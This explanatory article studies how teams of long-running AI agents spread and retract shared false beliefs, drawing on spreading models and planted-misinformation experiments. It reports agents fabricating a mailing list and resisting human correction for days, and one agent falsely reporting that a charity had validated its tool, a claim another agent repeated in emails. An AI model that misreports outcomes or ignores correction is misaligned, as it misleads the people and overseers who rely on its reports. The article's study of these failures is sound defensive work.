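# How teams of long-running AI agents notice and retract a false belief they all share

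## What it means for a team of agents to share a belief, and to retract it

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly takes an action with a tool, such as running a command or sending a message, and reads the result before taking the next one, keeping some memory as it goes. Developers now run agents in teams that work on one project for days or weeks. The agents share findings through messages, notes and files, and build on one another's conclusions. This saves effort, but it also means one agent's mistake can become a premise of the whole team's work. A shared false belief is a false claim that most or all of the agents in a team state or rely on. Retraction means withdrawing the belief, telling every agent and person who holds it, and dealing with any work they have based on it.

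A shared false belief is hard to notice because, when all the agents agree, no dispute draws attention to it. It is hard to retract because, by the time anyone finds the error, the agents may have used it in calculations, settings and emails that no longer mention the original claim. Journals have the same problem when they withdraw a paper that other papers already cite.

### Agents, contexts and stores

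A language model's output depends on its training and its context. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, defines context as the tokens (words and pieces of words) that go into the model when it generates text. A context has limited capacity and ends with the session. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that in long projects, "each new session begins with no memory of what came before".

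An agent that works for days needs notes outside its context. Its private memory is the notes it keeps for itself. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, for example, gives Claude models a directory that persists between sessions, where they can create, read, update and delete files. A shared store is memory, files or a database that several agents read and write, such as a code repository or a common spreadsheet. Text in either kind of storage affects an agent only once it enters that agent's context, so a false note can go unread for days and then mislead the first agent that opens it. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) observes that one agent differs from another only in its context, the software around it and the model underneath. Agents that share a model and read the same notes are therefore likely to make the same mistake.

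Some teams pass on work almost entirely through a shared store. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes sixteen agents that wrote a compiler over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions. Each session began in a fresh container (an isolated software environment) with no context. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file into a common folder, did the work, merged its code into the shared repository and removed the claim. Carlini built no other channel between the agents. He told them to keep extensive progress files up to date, because a new session had little else to orient it.

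### A real team: the AI Village

The best-documented long-running team is the AI Village, run by the research project AI Digest since April 2025. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* describes the set-up. Each agent has its own Linux computer, internet access, a Google workspace and a place in a group chat. The organisers set a new open-ended goal every few weeks. Between April and December 2025 the agents pursued sixteen goals, ranging from a charity fundraiser to a chess tournament, for 20 to 80 hours each. The Village began with four agents running for two hours a day. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports that it has since grown to 27 agents running for eight hours a day.

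Kozobarich also explains how an agent there carries information from one session to the next. Each session starts with a prompt containing the agent's identity, its tools, the current goal, recent chat, its memory file and a limited history of what it did on its computer. The agent then takes one action at a time, and after 40 actions it decides what to add to its memory file. When the file grows too long, the agent writes a summary and continues from that. AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the agents tested the file's 7,500-character limit and found that it took effect only when a memory needed shortening. Summaries like these tend to keep conclusions but lose the doubts and reasons that came with them. Within a session, an agent can often catch a mistake by checking its action logs. Several summaries later, only a line such as "I checked the document thoroughly"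 may remain, and the agent has no particular reason to question it.

The Village also produced an unusually clear case of a shared false belief, recounted in AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event*. While the agents were preparing an event for humans in June 2025, o3, a model from OpenAI, mentioned a mailing list of 93 people that had never existed. o3 told another agent, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to look it up, and Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contents, although several humans repeatedly told them there was nothing to recover. One agent tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the other agents and the helpdesk. The agents eventually gave up the belief. Tekofsky estimates that the episode took more than eight hours of every agent's time.

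Tekofsky cautions that the Village has only one instance of each model, with one accumulated memory, so it can show that a behaviour happens but not how often. The models of late 2025 also made things up far less than o3 did. The mailing list is good evidence that a whole team can hold a false belief for days despite direct correction, but poor evidence of how common this is among current models.

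### What "belief" means here

Here, an agent believes a claim if it states the claim or if its output relies on it. Nothing about retraction depends on whether language models have beliefs in any fuller sense. People can apply this definition by reading logs, files and messages. It also covers unstated claims. For example, an agent that searches its mailbox for the contents of a lost mailing list relies on the claim that the list existed, even if it never writes this down.

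Under this definition, an agent can hold two incompatible beliefs, and in practice agents do. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes a campaign in which the agents promoted a website for checking eligibility for benefits. The charity Heifer International turned them down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported the rejection to the other agents but falsely added that Heifer had "validated" the tool. Claude Opus 4.1 had received its own rejection from Heifer and understood it correctly. Its memory file, which went into every prompt, contained both the rejection and Sonnet's claim. Yet across dozens of emails Opus wrote that Heifer had validated the tool, and later that Heifer was deploying it worldwide. A retraction therefore has to be judged by what the agents go on to write and do, because a check for the truth in Opus's memory would have found it there.

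### Where a false belief can sit

Once a team has adopted a false claim, the claim can sit in four places:

- The contexts of agents at work. Text that an agent has already read keeps shaping its output until the session ends or a summary replaces it, even if someone has meanwhile corrected the file it came from.
- Stores, both private and shared. One claim may exist as a note, as a copy in another agent's memory and as half a sentence in a summary.
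- Derived conclusions, meaning stored statements that an agent worked out from earlier stored statements. These sit in stores too, but they need separate treatment because they need not mention the claim they came from, and a search for its wording will miss them.
- Effects in the outside world, such as a payment, a sent email or a changed setting on a machine. Often there is no literal undo, because the team does not control the thing it has affected.

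Correcting a source fact does not correct the conclusions an agent has already drawn from it. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) simulated a supply-chain assistant that received 24 source facts, six of them wrong, and stored its own conclusions as it went. Twenty steps after each fact arrived, the researchers audited it and replaced it if it was wrong. They then asked the assistant 462 questions in cases where a conclusion drawn from the old fact was out of date. With that conclusion still in memory, the assistant's accuracy was 0.907, even though the source fact had been corrected. Removing the conclusion raised accuracy to 0.996. Replacing it with an unrelated statement of the same form and length gave 0.991, so nearly all the harm came from what the old conclusion said rather than from the extra text. The setting is artificial, with yes-or-no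 questions about nonsense names, and a project in which conclusions feed into further conclusions for days could do better or worse.

### Correcting, deleting and retracting

Agents' memory systems commonly support both correcting a record and deleting it, but neither operation reliably removes what agents have already copied or concluded from the record. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that existing systems mostly treat a correction as a local edit, so a corrected fact can sit next to outdated conclusions drawn from its old version. Deletion typically removes one copy, while a summary that an agent wrote earlier still contains the content. Deletion can even make matters worse, because the deleted record was the natural starting point for tracing what else depends on it, and because an agent with an old copy sees no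 sign that the claim was wrong and may write it back.

Retracting a claim means marking it as withdrawn, telling everyone who holds it, and tracing its effects on later conclusions and actions. Researchers have studied these steps much less than retrieving or updating information. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues classified, 269 deal with retrieval and 127 with updating, but only 66 deal with forgetting and 27 with any form of rollback, the return to an earlier state. They present these counts as a map of the literature within a chosen scope, and the counts don't include what companies have built privately.

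### The temperature example

The following invented example has all of these elements. Five agents look after a machine that should not run hotter than 50 °C. Its sensors report numbers without units. On day 1, one agent consults an outdated document and records in the shared store that the readings are in Fahrenheit. The other four agents read the note and adopt this belief, b0, but the readings are actually in Celsius.

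The mean reading is 70. An agent converts it from Fahrenheit to Celsius, (70 − 32) × 5/9 ≈ 21, and stores belief b1, "the machine runs at 21 °C". Another agent derives b2, "no extra cooling is needed", from b1. A third belief, b3, "sensor 4 is faulty", has two independent supports, either of which would be reason enough to distrust the sensor. The first is that sensor 4 shows 30, which in Fahrenheit would be about −1 °C, an absurd value for a machine in a heated hall. The second is a maintenance report that lists a broken cable at sensor 4.

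On day 3 an agent edits the alarm file, which determines when the overheating alarm sounds. To set the alarm at 50 °C, it converts the temperature to Fahrenheit and enters 122. On day 4 another agent emails a supplier to cancel an order for cooling equipment. On day 6 the team finds the error.

| Item | Rests on | Position once the team knows the unit is Celsius |
|---|---|---|
| b0, "the readings are in Fahrenheit" | the outdated document | false |
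| b1, "the machine runs at 21 °C" | b0 and the mean reading | false; it runs at 70 °C |
| b2, "no extra cooling is needed" | b1 | false; the machine is 20 degrees over its limit |
| b3, "sensor 4 is faulty" | b0, and independently the maintenance report | still supported, by the report alone |
| Alarm file, day 3 | b0 | the alarm will stay silent until 122 °C |
| Email to the supplier, day 4 | b2 | the team has cancelled equipment that it needs |

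Changing "Fahrenheit" to "Celsius" in the shared store is quick but repairs only the first row. A complete retraction has to withdraw b0 wherever agents have copied it, including private memories and summaries, and reach any agent in mid-session with b0 in its context. It also has to deal with the outdated document, since an agent that opens it on day 8 could otherwise record b0 again. A lasting notice that b0 was wrong, and why, would also guard against old copies.

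The team then has to work out b1 again from the correct unit, followed by b2. It should keep b3, but record that b3 now rests on the maintenance report alone and check that the report's writer did not also rely on b0. Discarding everything derived from b0 would be simpler but wasteful. In the experiment by Chae and colleagues, only about a quarter of the stored conclusions derived from a corrected fact were wrong after the correction.

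The team should set the limit in the alarm file to 50 before tidying any notes, because the machine has no effective protection until then. The team can't unsend the email, but an agent can write to the supplier again and ask to reinstate the order, which may now cost more or arrive later. The people responsible for the machine also need to know that it has been running at 70 °C since at least day 1, because they may want to inspect it for damage.

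## How one error becomes everyone's premise

In the temperature example, four agents adopt a false note written by a fifth. How likely this is in a real team depends on who reads whose output, how often a reader uses a false claim, and how often agents drop one on their own. Several research groups measured this in 2026, mostly by planting a false claim in a small team and following it for a few rounds.

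### A spreading model

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, treat a false claim as something that agents catch from one another. They draw the team as a graph, with an arrow from agent j to agent i if j's output enters i's context. For each agent i and each round t, sᵢ(t) is the probability that the agent has adopted the claim, that is, states it or relies on it. Two constants describe the agents' behaviour:

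- The passing-on rate β is the probability that one holder's output leads one reader to adopt the claim in the next round.
- The recovery rate δ is the probability that a holder drops the claim in a given round, whether by forgetting it, noticing the mistake or checking an outside source.

The probability for the next round is then

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β sⱼ(t))],

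where the product runs over every agent j whose output i reads. The first term covers holders that keep the claim. The second covers agents that did not have it and catch it from at least one of the agents they read. The product is the chance that all those exposures fail, so an agent that reads two holders is more at risk than an agent that reads one.

While few agents hold the claim, the equation simplifies, and over repeated rounds the expected number of holders tends to change by a factor of 1 − δ + βρ(A) per round. The matrix A records who reads whom, and ρ(A) is its spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. Roughly, ρ(A) is the factor by which copies of a message would multiply per round if every agent forwarded everything it received. An early error grows if βρ(A) > δ, because the growth factor then exceeds 1. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent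 Networks* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work that network models of epidemics have thresholds of the same kind.

If five agents all read one another, each output reaches four readers and ρ(A) = 4. Xie and colleagues ran such a team and fitted β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025 to the results. With these values and one initial holder, the equation gives about 2.5 expected holders after one round, 3.9 after two and 4.6 after three.

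Making agents better at dropping false claims isn't enough in this team. The table gives the growth factor for the fitted values and for some invented ones.

| Passing-on rate β | Recovery rate δ | Growth factor, 1 − δ + 4β | A new false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 (fitted) | 0.025 (fitted) | 2.46 | grows |
| 0.37 | 1 | 1.48 | grows |
| 0.20 | 0.5 | 1.30 | grows |
| 0.20 | 1 | 0.80 | dies out |
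| 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.90 | dies out |

In the second row, every holder drops the claim after a single round, but the claim still spreads because each holder has by then passed it to 1.48 others on average. Agents drop it and later pick it up again, and in the equation's steady state about 23% of them hold it at any moment. For the claim to die out, β has to fall below 0.25 even with perfect recovery, and below about 0.006 at the fitted recovery rate. The temperature team could therefore ask every agent to reconsider b0 and still not get rid of it, if the agents keep taking the unit from one another's notes. Xie and colleagues propose a layer that screens messages between agents, which works mainly by lowering β.

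### Where the growth condition fails

In a one-way chain, each agent reads only the agent before it. No message returns to its sender, so ρ(A) = 0 and the condition βρ(A) > δ cannot hold, however readily the agents pass things on. Yet when Xie and colleagues ran a chain of five agents, an average of 92% of the agents held the planted item at the end.

The condition doesn't capture this because it describes growth through loops, in which a claim keeps circulating and reaches more agents each time. In a chain, the claim can reach every agent in a single pass. With the fitted β of 0.92, the probability that it crosses all four links in one pass is 0.92⁴, or about 0.72, and a link that fails gets another chance in the next round. The model predicts that the claim eventually fades from the chain, but very slowly. At the fitted δ of 0.005, the first agent, which reads nobody, would take about 140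 rounds to reach an even chance of having dropped it, while later agents would keep catching it again from the agent before them. Meeting the condition can therefore indicate that a team is at risk, but failing to meet it is no evidence of safety. The full equation describes chains much better, and its curve closely followed the observed one.

In these runs the planted item was a meaningless random codeword, and an agent counted as a holder if its output contained the codeword. So β measured how readily agents repeat something, not how readily they believe it. Xie and colleagues later fitted the equation to logs of attacks that used meaningful false claims. For two teams in which all agents shared one conversation, β was 0.27 and 0.36, close to the codeword value, although the curves matched the data less well.

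The equation also assumes that each exposure is an independent attempt. Agents that run on the same model and read the same note will probably react alike, so a real team may be more likely than the equation implies to adopt a claim unanimously or not at all. Xie and colleagues describe the growth condition as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

### Entry points and reviewers

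The same researchers planted a meaningful claim, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, in teams built with six common software frameworks for running agents. They put the notice in the standing instructions of the agent that started the work. Each team had only three or four agents. In five of the six frameworks, every agent adopted the notice. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89% of agents did.

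Some of these teams included a reviewer or quality-assurance agent, but these agents did not reliably stop the error from spreading. In the LangChain set-up, for instance, the reviewer came last and read only the earlier agents' output. By then the requirements, design and code could all be based on the same notice, so they would agree with one another.

How far an error spread depended heavily on where it entered. In two frameworks, LangGraph and CrewAI, workers exchange messages with a coordinating agent but not directly with one another. An error planted in the coordinator reached every agent in both. An error planted in a worker could spread only if the coordinator took it up, and it reached 9.7% of the agents in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. The temperature team has no coordinator, but its shared store occupies the same position. The agent that wrote b0 there in effect planted the error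 in a coordinator. If it had only mentioned b0 to one colleague, the error might have gone no further.

These runs are a severe test because developers train models to follow their standing instructions, so a claim placed there carries more authority than a colleague's message. In a separate experiment, Xie and colleagues inserted a plainly worded false claim as an ordinary message. It corrupted the final product in at most about 12% of runs, except in one combination of framework and task, where it did so in 47%. Claims that the researchers disguised did so far more often. A teammate's honest mistake probably carries more weight than a bare assertion but less than an official instruction, since it arrives in the normal course of work and usually comes with a reason.

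### When the truth is also available

In the framework runs, few agents had any evidence against the planted claim. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested teams that did. They wrote 120 short stories in which characters move an object, and gave each of five agents one character's view. No agent saw every move, so none could be sure where the object ended up, but the agents could work it out by combining what they had seen.

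Each story ran in two versions. In one, all five agents reported honestly. In the other, one of the two agents that had seen the last move falsely placed the object in its previous location. The other witness gave the same true testimony in both versions. The agents read all the testimony, discussed it for three rounds and voted. The researchers counted only the votes of the four agents that never lied and required three votes for a majority.

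With three models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5), this gave 360 runs of each version. A majority found the true location in 72.5% of the honest runs and in 14.2% of the deceptive ones. Grok-4.5 did best of the three when every agent was honest and worst when one lied.

The drop makes the agents' reasoning look worse than it was. By design, the false testimony left two consistent accounts of each story, depending on whether the liar or the honest witness was unreliable. An agent that had not seen the last move could not tell which account was true, so its best answer was "unknown". Teams that reached no consensus, 42.2% of the deceptive runs, were arguably right to stay undecided. The clearer failures are the 43.3% of runs in which a majority settled on the false location, compared with 4.4% when everyone was honest.

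About 85% of the final gap in correct majorities was already there once the agents had read the testimony, before any discussion. Discussion then pushed each group further in the direction it was already leaning. The share of correct majorities rose by 10.8 percentage points in the honest runs, and the share of false majorities rose by 15.8 points in the deceptive ones.

Yan and colleagues also traced each statement back through the chain of repeated claims to its evidence root, the original testimony. The agents cited the true and the false testimony about equally often, but 70.7% of the statements by the three agents who did not see the last move endorsed the false account, and 25.4% the true one. This is partly because one or two honest agents had last seen the object in the false location and said so. The false account also passed through more retellings. By the third round, statements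 that rested only on the false testimony were on average 2.7 steps from the original, compared with 1.3 steps for those that rested only on the true testimony. After several steps, an agent is reading one colleague's summary of another's summary, and a single witness's claim can look like the view of the group.

### Repetition that passes for confirmation

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, studied how false claims spread through a shared store as well as through messages. They invented 540 false claims, ranging from the ordinary (a pop group has a new member) to the impossible (there is a largest prime number). In each trial, one agent, the fabricator, promoted a claim to five honest agents for ten rounds. All six exchanged messages, kept private notes and searched a small shared simulated web, which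 at first contained only genuine background pages. The fabricator published an article there every round, and so did any honest agent that accepted the claim.

When the researchers gave a model only the claim and asked for its verdict, it accepted 0% to 9.1% of the claims, depending on the model. In the network, the honest agents' final acceptance rate ranged from 33.7% to 96.0% across ten models and three patterns of who could message whom. The table gives the averages over the three patterns for five of the models.

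| Model | Accepts the claim alone | Accepts it in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 50.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 88.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 94.5% |

In one case from these trials, repetition persuaded a cautious agent to accept the false claim that Amazon has an internal drone logistics division called Project Bindweed. In round 1, the agent, which was running Claude Sonnet 5, found one article about the division and sensibly remained uncertain because a single source needed corroboration. In round 2 it found a second article, announced that two independent sources now confirmed the division, accepted the claim and published an article of its own. The two sources were not independent, because only agents in the trial had ever written about Project Bindweed and everything they wrote traced back to the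 fabricator. The agent was right to seek corroboration, but it should have checked how many separate origins the evidence had instead of counting articles.

The gap between the two columns of the table reflects more than repetition, because a model that answered alone saw no articles, while agents in the network could find at least one article in favour of the claim and none against it. Yu and colleagues tested the channels separately for one small model, Qwen3-8B. Acceptance was 85.0% with search alone, compared with 84.4% with all channels open. It was 27.5% with messages alone and 6.6% with private notes alone. When the honest agents never published anything, acceptance was still 83.1%. For this model, the fabricator's articles were nearly enough to produce the full effect, and the honest agents' repetition added little. More cautious models may depend more on repetition, as the Bindweed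 agent did, but the researchers did not run the same comparison on them.

Restricting which agents could message each other gave little protection because they all searched the same web, so every article could reach every agent. For most models, final acceptance was much the same whether the agents could all message one another, formed a tree or split into two communities. A graph of messages alone would omit the links through shared sources, so a team that applies the spreading model to itself has to count shared files as well.

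A further trial suggests that the skill of the model writing the false claim matters. Yu and colleagues used Qwen3-8B as the fabricator and varied the model running the honest agents, on a sample of 100 claims. In fully connected networks, Claude Opus 5 agents accepted 10% of the claims, compared with 47% when the fabricator was also Claude Opus 5. Agents running the small model Llama-3.1-8B accepted 81% from Qwen3-8B, compared with 65% when the fabricator was also Llama-3.1-8B. A capable model that makes an honest mistake may also argue for it well.

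### When the source falls silent

Two of these studies tested whether a false belief fades once the agent that introduced it is removed and can no longer repeat it.

Yan and colleagues repeated their 120 stories with GPT-5.5 and had one witness to the last move leave after the written testimony, before any discussion. When that witness left without saying anything useful, the other four agents found the true location in 93 stories. When it left after giving false testimony, they found it in 37. In the last round, 273 honest agents across the 120 stories still cited the false testimony, and 197 endorsed its answer. When the liar stayed and argued, the false account spread to more agents, but the voting results were similar.

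In experiments with two small models, Yu and colleagues withdrew the fabricator at round 5 and followed the honest agents to round 10. Acceptance of the claim stayed within 0.8 percentage points of its earlier level, however plausible the claim was. Keeping the fabricator active for those rounds would have added at most 2.6 points. The agents could still search the old articles and kept their notes, so the information available to them was no less favourable to the claim than before. Acceptance fell substantially only when the researchers added corrections.

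Private notes may weaken, preserve or strengthen a false belief, depending on the model. In *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (ICLR 2026), Xu, An and colleagues tested 13 models on 4,838 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question alone, then again after a conversation in which every other agent supported the same wrong answer. In another version, it answered later with only a summary of the conversation. Of the questions GPT-5 had answered correctly alone, it got 27% wrong straight after the conversation but only 3% wrong with the summary. The corresponding figures were 53% and 49% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and 62% and 85% for Llama-3.1-8B.

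This study scripted its conversations and let only one agent change its mind, so it measured pressure on an individual, not spread through a team. The models are also mostly from 2024 and 2025. Still, the range is wide enough that a team can't assume its agents' summaries will filter out errors.

Late correction is plausibly harder than early correction, because more work rests on the error by then. In support, Xie and colleagues report 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 "polluted rounds" when they corrected an error at step 2, 4 or 6 of a workflow, respectively. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because they define polluted rounds as the amount of erroneous material the team produced before the correction. A later correction leaves more time to produce it, so the count rises partly by definition. It measures how much there is to clean up, not whether agents resist a late correction more than an early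 one.

### Teams with no hostile member

The liars and fabricators in these experiments had instructions to mislead and never to give way. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) tested agents without such instructions in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*. Three agents with identical instructions, aiming only to answer correctly, debated questions of common sense, fact and moral judgement. One, two or all three had first read a short false passage that pointed to a wrong answer.

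The researchers compared each debate with a majority vote among three separate answers from the same model, with the same number of agents having read the passage. This comparison matters because two uninformed agents can outvote one misinformed agent without debating. With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the vote without debate. On the moral questions it was worse, by 7 to 12 percentage points when the debate ended in a vote, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded the others.

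With two or three misinformed agents, debate usually helped, by up to 24 points when the agents voted and up to 29 when the last speaker's answer counted as the group's. Even when all the agents had read the same false passage, not all of them believed it, which probably gave them something to discuss. But after debate, a team in which all three had read the passage still scored 16 to 45 points below a single agent that had not.

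The misinformed agents disagreed more often than other agents, which gave them more chances to win someone over. When an uninformed agent faced a disagreement, it switched to a misinformed agent's answer no more often than to any other dissenter's. Others also adopted a misinformed agent's answer more often when it spoke last (24% to 62% of cases) than when it spoke first (at most 17%).

Becker and colleagues also found that a one-sentence warning that the supplied information might be unreliable weakened the effect. The warning raised accuracy by up to 18 points in fully misinformed teams that voted, and it did not significantly reduce accuracy when the information was true. In the spreading model, the warning lowers β. By contrast, an agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote never improved the result, since the others had already stated their answers.

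### Planted errors and errors that arise by themselves

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers planted the error. This lets them track one known falsehood and compare runs with and without it, but it doesn't show how often a working team makes such an error on its own or how far a typical one spreads.

Planted errors may spread more easily than natural ones. In their debates, Becker and colleagues used only passages that two judge models had confirmed as pointing to the wrong answer. On the two types of question with only two possible answers, those passages reduced a single agent's accuracy three to seven times as much as the other passages did. An agent ordered to fabricate and never concede also differs from an honest one, which may withdraw a mistake when questioned. The experiments lasted at most ten rounds of interaction, so they provide little evidence about errors that a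 team would have caught days later by running into their consequences.

Natural errors can also be worse than planted ones. One agent in the AI Village invented the mailing list without meaning to deceive anyone, and the false belief survived repeated correction by humans. None of the planted claims in the spreading experiments was tested that way. Research on such cases has begun. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) follows invented statements along chains of agents and tests planted errors in a separate experiment. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes how one agent's invented claim can enter its neighbours' contexts, reappear in their output and gain credibility through repetition.

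Planting an error in one agent also leaves out a case that may be common in practice, where several agents that share a model arrive at the same false belief without passing it to one another. Xie and colleagues' equation has no term for this. If all five agents in the temperature example open the outdated document themselves, they may all conclude that the readings are in Fahrenheit before any of them writes a note. Making them more sceptical of one another's messages would not prevent this.

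## Signs that a unanimous team is wrong

Agents that copy one another or run on the same model can agree unanimously on a claim with very little evidence, so a team cannot rely on disagreement to reveal a shared false belief. It can instead count the separate sources the evidence comes from, look for results that do not fit the belief, ask each agent for its answer in private, or have a fresh agent redo the work from raw data.

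### Why agreement stops being evidence

Suppose the sensor readings are equally likely to be in Fahrenheit or Celsius, and an agent that investigates the question is right 70% of the time. If one agent investigates and answers "Fahrenheit", there is a 70% chance that it is right. If four more agents investigate independently and agree, the chance rises to 0.7⁵/(0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵), or about 98.6%. If the four copy the first agent's answer instead, the chance stays at 70%.

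The same five messages can come about in different ways. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves for two reports that no rule can give the right probability in every case if it uses only the reports and their accuracy. The rule must also take into account how the reports came about.

Agents can also share a mistake without copying each other. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) analyses agents whose outputs depend on the truth only through a shared internal representation, as may happen when they run on similar models. Every agent misses whatever that representation leaves out. Adding agents doesn't remove the resulting error, and no statistic computed from their outputs can distinguish a correct consensus from a wrong one.

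### The effective number of independent opinions

A formula from survey statistics gives a rough measure of how much a group's agreement is worth. If n agents have an average correlation r between their errors, the effective number of independent opinions is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

When the correlation r between agents' mistakes is 0, five agents count as five independent ones, and when r is 1, they are always wrong on the same questions and count as one. With r = 0.8, five agents count as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.8) = 5/4.2, or about 1.19. Ten agents would count as about 1.22, and no number of them could count as more than 1/r = 1.25.

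*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the number of independent agents, m, whose average would have the same variance as that of n agents with correlated errors. Suppose each agent errs with probability p, and the errors of any two agents have correlation r. If an error is recorded as 1 and a correct answer as 0, each record has variance p(1 − p) and each pair has covariance rp(1 − p). The average of the n records then has variance p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, and the average for m independent agents would have variance p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal gives m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

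A team needs questions with known answers to estimate r. The estimate is also an average over many questions, so the agents may be far less independent on a particular belief than it implies. If five agents took a claim from the same note, they count as one agent for that claim, however independently they usually work.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after the researchers accounted for common developers and architectures.

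In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, so the vote often discarded a correct minority.

Unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and they were right on 290 of those (90.9%). If equally accurate models had made their errors independently, their unanimous answers would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli counted the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct, and some items were ambiguous, so a few of the models' errors may be reasonable readings.

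Newer models are not necessarily more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models chose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would have. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher correlation between errors in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes most forecasters wrong at once, but among human forecasters it is typically only 0.1 to 0.3.

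| Source | Models | Mean error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3, forecasting | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 frontier models, comparing responses | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Kohli | 9, judging sentence pairs | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open models with two prompts each, comparing responses | 0.21 | 3.5 |

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the probability that two models both accept a false claim as

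p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each accepts false claims. If both rates are 20% and r = 0.36, both models accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering r to 0.26 reduces this only to 8.2%, because much of the overlap comes from the error rates themselves. When the researchers read the judgements of 15 open models from their internal activations, pairs from different families had a correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 within families. Yet joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second way of reading the activations it rose slightly.

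Mixing strong and weak models lowers the correlation much more. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 between frontier models and small open ones. But the small models were wrong far more often, and the vote of a mixed panel of eleven models was slightly less accurate than that of the three frontier models from different companies (91.5% against 93.3%).

### Counting evidence roots instead of supporters

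The most direct remedy for copying is to count the separate observations or documents a belief goes back to. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) treats two claims as independent support only if each has at least one known evidence root and the two have no roots in common.

Bara tested the difference between reports and roots by having a small language model read memos about a fictional company and estimate its revenue. A program combined the estimates into a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. With one estimate, the range contained it in 94.0% of cases. With 32 estimates from the same memo, which the program treated as independent, the range contained it in only 26.3%. In a separate comparison with 16 estimates, the range contained the true revenue in 40.0% of cases when all the estimates came from one memo and 92.7% when each came from a different memo.

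Counting a claim's origins takes little work if the team has recorded where each claim came from, as described in the later section on belief logs. Reconstructing the origins from the text afterwards is unreliable, because agents constantly reword one another's findings. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested a standard near-duplicate detector on 200 news articles. The detector matched 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the versions that a language model had reworded.

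Agents may also ignore how many original sources a claim has, even when they are told. Metales and colleagues gave models false claims about invented people. The claims were supported by one report, three copies of that report, or three copies with a note that they were reprints of a single story. The table gives the share of false claims each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies and the note |
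|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The note had no effect on the two small models. It lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate too far, since three copies should count for as much as a single report, which the model accepted 64% of the time. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so the note also reduced acceptance of true claims. A program that merges the copies before an agent reads them would avoid both problems.

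A root count of one shows that support for a belief is thin, not that the belief is false, since many true beliefs have only one root. A count can also be too high because two documents drew on a common source that nobody recorded. Even when all the roots are true, the conclusion can be false. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that read a shared feed accepted rumours more than half the time, whether the decision came from a majority vote or from a judge with access to the original material. The paper suggests recording which links between facts an agent has added, because those links may lack evidence.

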